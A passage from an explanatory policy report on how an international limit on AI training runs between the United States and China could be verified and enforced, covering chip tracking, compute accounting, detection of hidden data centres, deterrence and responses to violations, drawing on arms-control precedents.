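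Earlier treaties offer little guidance on how to end such an agreement once it has served its purpose. Finke reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly deal with a country that wants to leave early. A fixed end date would be easy to check, but it wouldn't depend on whether AI had become safer. One condition suggested in the draft treaty is a safety field with a record of solving problems over several years. That is more closely tied to safety, but countries could much more easily dispute whether it had been met.

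Five years is also more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. The comparison is rough because a limit on the size of training runs would let AI keep improving through better algorithms and data, whereas the countries in Gan's model stop completely. The model applies more directly to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040. Gan suggests restarting earlier or setting stricter detection standards as the pause goes on.

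### Promises that leave all the capacity in place

Developers have so far restrained themselves voluntarily, if at all. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is the commitment problem again, since a company that pauses alone keeps its chips and staff but gives rivals time to overtake it.

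In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Of these, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should set a pace and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

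On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, AP reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Auditors and evaluators may notice a dangerous project earlier, but neither the accord nor the September promises limit the size of a training run.

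The United States and China have agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to both governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text says "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

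Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and China's state news agency reported that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement on military decisions. At a summit there that week, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

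No binding limit on training appears to have followed by late November. The talks could still lead to one, since Scher and colleagues list hotlines among the measures governments could take now and imagine a joint declaration by the two countries as a first stage. A hotline could help governments learn of an accident sooner, but a government secretly breaking a limit would be unlikely to use it to report the violation.

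Even without an agreement, the United States restricts China's computing power by limiting sales of advanced chips, although VOA reports that it has licensed some, including Nvidia's H200. In Gan's model, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months, while halving the rate at which it copies the leader adds 2.9, so protecting algorithms from theft may delay the follower more than withholding chips does.

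## Could a limit on AI training be verified and enforced as arms limits are?

If the United States and China agreed to ban training runs above a certain size, each would have to find the other's AI chips, check that the declared chips were not being used for a forbidden run, and look for sites the other had not declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a government trying to cheat will exploit whichever of these tasks the inspectors do worst. Even perfect monitoring of declared data centres would achieve little if a government could hide another one.

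### Finding the chips

Inspectors would start from a baseline declaration of each country's data centres and chips, as arms inspectors do with tanks. They would then check a random sample of chips against the list and install cameras to detect any later removals. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could set up the registry and the counts in under a year, because neither needs new technology. They have low confidence in most of their estimates, which assume political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks.

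Chips could also report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show roughly how far it was from each one. This would expose less than a visit would, but each chip would need a secret key that nobody could extract and use to impersonate it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that this would take two to four years.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms make the special memory the processors need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that monitors could therefore track every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. They think nobody could build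 a secret factory for such chips today.

The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them but had located the buildings for only about 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more research would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Like the Allied inspectors in Germany, monitors would lack a reliable baseline. Compulsory declarations and intelligence agencies would shrink the gap, but nobody knows by how much.

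### What the declared chips are doing

Training and inference both consist of basic arithmetic, so a forbidden training run can look much like permitted work. The surest check is to cut power to the chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control declared chips mainly because they would always have this option. But the draft treaty is meant to keep today's AI systems running, so inspectors also need ways to monitor chips while they are in use.

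One option is to limit how fast chips can exchange data. A large training run links thousands of chips that constantly share results, while a few dozen or a few hundred can run a finished model. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and leave only a slow connection between groups, fast enough for text but too slow for training. Scher and Thiergart think this would take less than a year and would not require access to anyone's code. Like the containers in Nepal, the limit would leave the equipment with its owner but make it harder to use for the forbidden purpose. It might also block permitted work with images and video, and it would stop working if developers learned to train models with much less communication between chips.

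Inspectors could learn far more by repeating parts of a declared training run. The developer would record the data, the code and successive versions of the model, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen segments to see whether the results matched. Rerunning them on the inspectors' own computers would expose the developer's most valuable secrets, so the two sides would have to build a computing cluster that both trusted to reveal only whether the results matched, much like the neutral judge that Fetter and Garwin imagined for tanks.

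After checking individual runs, inspectors could add up the verified work and see whether enough chip time was left over for a forbidden run. UN inspectors used similar accounting for Iraq's chemical weapons. Unexplained remainders caused problems there and would do so here too. For example, chips often repeat operations to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10^25.

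The lower the limit, the less error inspectors can accept. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier breakout example performs about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. If inspectors account for 95 percent of that, about 6 × 10^25 FLOP remain unaccounted for, which is an eighth of a run of 5 × 10^26 but 60 times the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24. To rule out even one run of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9 percent of the cluster's work. Baker and colleagues expect measurements from outside the chips to leave significant margins of error, so accounting alone could not enforce such a low ceiling.

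### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues sort the possible verification methods into six layers. A complete version of any layer would cover all the tasks on its own, so a party that wanted to cheat would have to defeat every layer in use. The table's build times for the technical layers are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024, and the rest of the table follows Baker and colleagues.

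| Layer | What it would show | State of the method | Time to build | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code and data each chip used | Basic versions exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them | 3–5 years for secure new chips | Code, data and models, if the protection fails |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Needs development, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | 2–5 years for a related device | The traffic itself, and more if the tap hides spying equipment |
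| Sensors for power use and similar signs | Whether the chips do more work than their owner declares | Simple sensors, but unsolved problems in the analysis | Under 2 years for sensor readings, 1–5 years for reruns | Little from the sensors, but code and models during reruns |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Ready to set up | Little preparation | Anything staff disclose beyond the agreed subjects |
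| Interviews with staff | Violations that staff reveal by accident | Ready to set up | Little preparation | Answers that go beyond the agreed questions |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and projects, even without the other side's consent | In use | None | Whatever the agencies can obtain |

The related device in the second row is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof case and monitors or restricts the chip's work. Scher and Thiergart think a version for existing chips might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

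The UK's AI Security Institute has already tried one piece of the technology inside chips, a hardware feature called Confidential Computing that lets several parties run an agreed program on data they keep secret from each other. The institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test AI safety confidentially. But the pilot's participants were cooperating, whereas a treaty would have to withstand a government willing to spend billions on cheating. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of such security technology. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By comparison, they mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on secure processors.

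The methods that rely on people are ready to use, but nobody knows how well they would work. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini, and so many people are hard to keep quiet. One defector's flight from Iraq in 1995 led inspectors to more documents than four years of visits had. However, a government could confine a secret project to a small group of loyal staff, and that group could shrink as AI takes over engineering work.

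Work from 2026 suggests that the technology for verifying a limit on AI training is still far from ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that international proposals depend on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade", such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof that a training run complied. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic for both sides to check later. The design would help with declared clusters but does not address undeclared ones.

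Publishing such designs is also risky. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which looks for ways to check compliance with a ban on research, warns that work on verification could help evaders. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some methods so that experts can test them, and keeping others secret.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared sites to fail before the other tasks do. Large data centres use a lot of power and have conspicuous cooling equipment, but smaller ones look like ordinary commercial buildings. The table combines their findings with the speed per chip from the earlier breakout example.

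| Chips at the site | Prospects of finding it | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Time to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Good, though a state might still hide it | 7 hours | 145 days |
| 10,000 | Good unless the owner hides it | 3 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | Poor | 29 days | 40 years |
| 100 | Very poor | 10 months | 400 years |

A site with 1,000 chips could break the draft treaty's limit within a month, and satellites would probably not pick it out. The world has between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres with at least that much power. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban only training runs above 10^27 FLOP, which a site with 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach. A high limit is therefore much easier to verify, but it allows training closer to the level that might be dangerous.

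Better algorithms make the search harder every year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as in the breakout example, then after two years a hidden site with 10,000 chips could match the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in about five months instead of four years. Monitors who track new chips well could at least keep the hidden stock from growing, so the search would matter most when the agreement begins.

These detection limits are uncertain. The figure of 10,000 chips is based on one researcher's computer program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which found every large site in his sample but missed all four small ones. Intelligence agencies may do much better, especially if they combine images with informers and sales records. But Koopmanschap and Barten assess only what is technically possible, not whether China would let American inspectors follow up a suspicion.

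### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

Like soldiers and centrifuges, AI chips can be used for both permitted and forbidden purposes, and their owner can return to the forbidden use. They are quite different in other respects.

AI chips are much harder to replace than small arms. A country that lost access to TSMC's factories would struggle to replace 100,000 advanced chips at any price. In this respect, AI chips are more like the battleships of the 1920s, which only a few shipyards could build. The difficulty of replacing chips is the best reason to think a limit could work.

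A finished model, however, is easier to keep than a weapon. Witnesses confirmed that the IRA's guns were beyond use, but no witness could confirm that a model is gone, because it is a computer file and its owner may have another copy. If a government finished a forbidden training run before anyone noticed, seizing its chips would not remove the model, but it would limit the damage, because the government would need chips to use the model on a large scale.

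Algorithms become about three times as effective each year, so a limit on training also loses force in a way that Germany's limit of 100,000 soldiers did not. Baker and colleagues think limits on computing power probably can't hold back a particular AI capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to give governments time to understand new systems and prepare defences before everyone has them. This aim is more modest than the draft treaty's, even though Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic about verification.

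Finally, chips do not defend territory, whereas Southern Sudan's army could protect polling stations. The United States and China would keep their armies and nuclear weapons under an agreement, so neither would face the danger that makes disarmament frightening in a civil war. Such an agreement would therefore be closer to the peace treaties between states that Walter discusses. However, Scher and colleagues list AI that undermines nuclear deterrence among the risks they want to prevent. If such AI is possible, missiles might no longer protect a country that falls far behind in developing it.

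### Does the ability to resume training deter cheating?

A retained army deters an attack because it can hurt the attacker at once. A country that has kept its AI chips can answer cheating only by resuming its own training, which takes months to have an effect and restarts the race both sides wanted to avoid. Iran tried a similar response when it expanded uranium enrichment from 2019, but this failed to bring the United States back into the nuclear agreement. That is only one case, however, and Iran was much weaker than the United States.

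Whether the threat deters cheating depends on how much a head start is worth. Suppose a government trains in secret for five months before its rival finds out, and the rival needs another three months to restart. The cheat is then eight months ahead, and keeps that lead if both move at the same speed. If AI improves steadily and rivals can copy each other, the lead is useful, but the victim can probably live with it and may catch up. Under these conditions, retained chips could deter cheating fairly well, because the cheat gains little and loses the benefits of the agreement.

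Retained chips would deter cheating least if AI began to do AI research, the situation that the draft treaty is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues think that far more capable systems could then follow within months or a few years. An eight-month lead would grow, and the cheat might use it to stop its rival from ever catching up. The rival, like Fearon's cheated gunslinger, could then no longer punish the cheat. As in the earlier worked example, no division of the benefits can sustain a deal when moving first is worth that much.

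Governments could make the threat stronger by keeping staff and chips ready to restart training within days. But the same preparations would help a government cheat, and the other side could not tell which purpose they served. Early detection is very important because a rival that finds a violation in the first month loses far less than one that finds it in the fifth.

### Proposed responses to a violation

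Inspectors will often have suspicions without proof. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate one site closely or demand more intrusive checks there. If doubts remain, they could demand a temporary shutdown of the suspect cluster or impose partial penalties. This would reduce the risk of punishing an innocent party, but each step takes time. In the 24 days that the Iran agreement allowed for resolving a dispute over access, a site with 10,000 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP eight times.

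Inspectors also have to work out whether a company acted alone or with its government's support. Baker and colleagues would require governments to report violations on their territory, so that a failure to report would suggest complicity, though a government might also fail to report a violation because it had not noticed it.

| Response | Intended effect | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and seizure of chips | A government stops a company that breaks the rules | Useless if the government itself is cheating |
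| Resuming training | The cheat loses the benefits of the agreement | Restarts the race, perhaps too late |
| Sanctions and export controls | Cheating becomes expensive, and new chips stop arriving | Too slow to stop a run on chips the cheat already has |
| Chips that stop working without a licence | The forbidden run becomes impossible | Needs secure chips, and lets one side shut down the other's computers |
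| Sabotage or military attack | The cheat loses its chips | Could start a war, and copies of the model may survive |

Sanctions worked better against Iraq in the 1990s than against Iran in 2025. Export controls on AI chips might hurt more because so few companies make them, but they would do little to stop a government that already had 100,000 chips and needed only five months for its training run.

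Licences are the only response in the table that could take effect faster than a party could cheat. Al Ramiah and colleagues include them among the measures that would block a forbidden training run in advance, whereas fines come afterwards. A chip would run for a fixed time and then need a new licence. If both the United States and China had to approve each renewal, neither could keep its chips running after the other had caught it cheating. But either could also refuse renewal in an unrelated quarrel and shut down computers that the other's hospitals and banks relied on. This is Walter's "mutual hostage taking" again, but acting on a false alarm would be much more dangerous here.

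An attack on a large data centre would destroy chips more reliably than the bombing of Iran destroyed its uranium, because the data centre is hard to move. But the bombing also ended the inspections that had shown where the uranium was, and an attack on a data centre could drive what remained of a programme into smaller, hidden sites. Scher and colleagues believe that the United States and China together could suppress dangerous AI projects elsewhere, which is plausible for a small country with a few thousand chips. However, the United States and China have most of the capacity to break the limit themselves, and the risk of nuclear war makes a threat by either to attack the other hard to believe.
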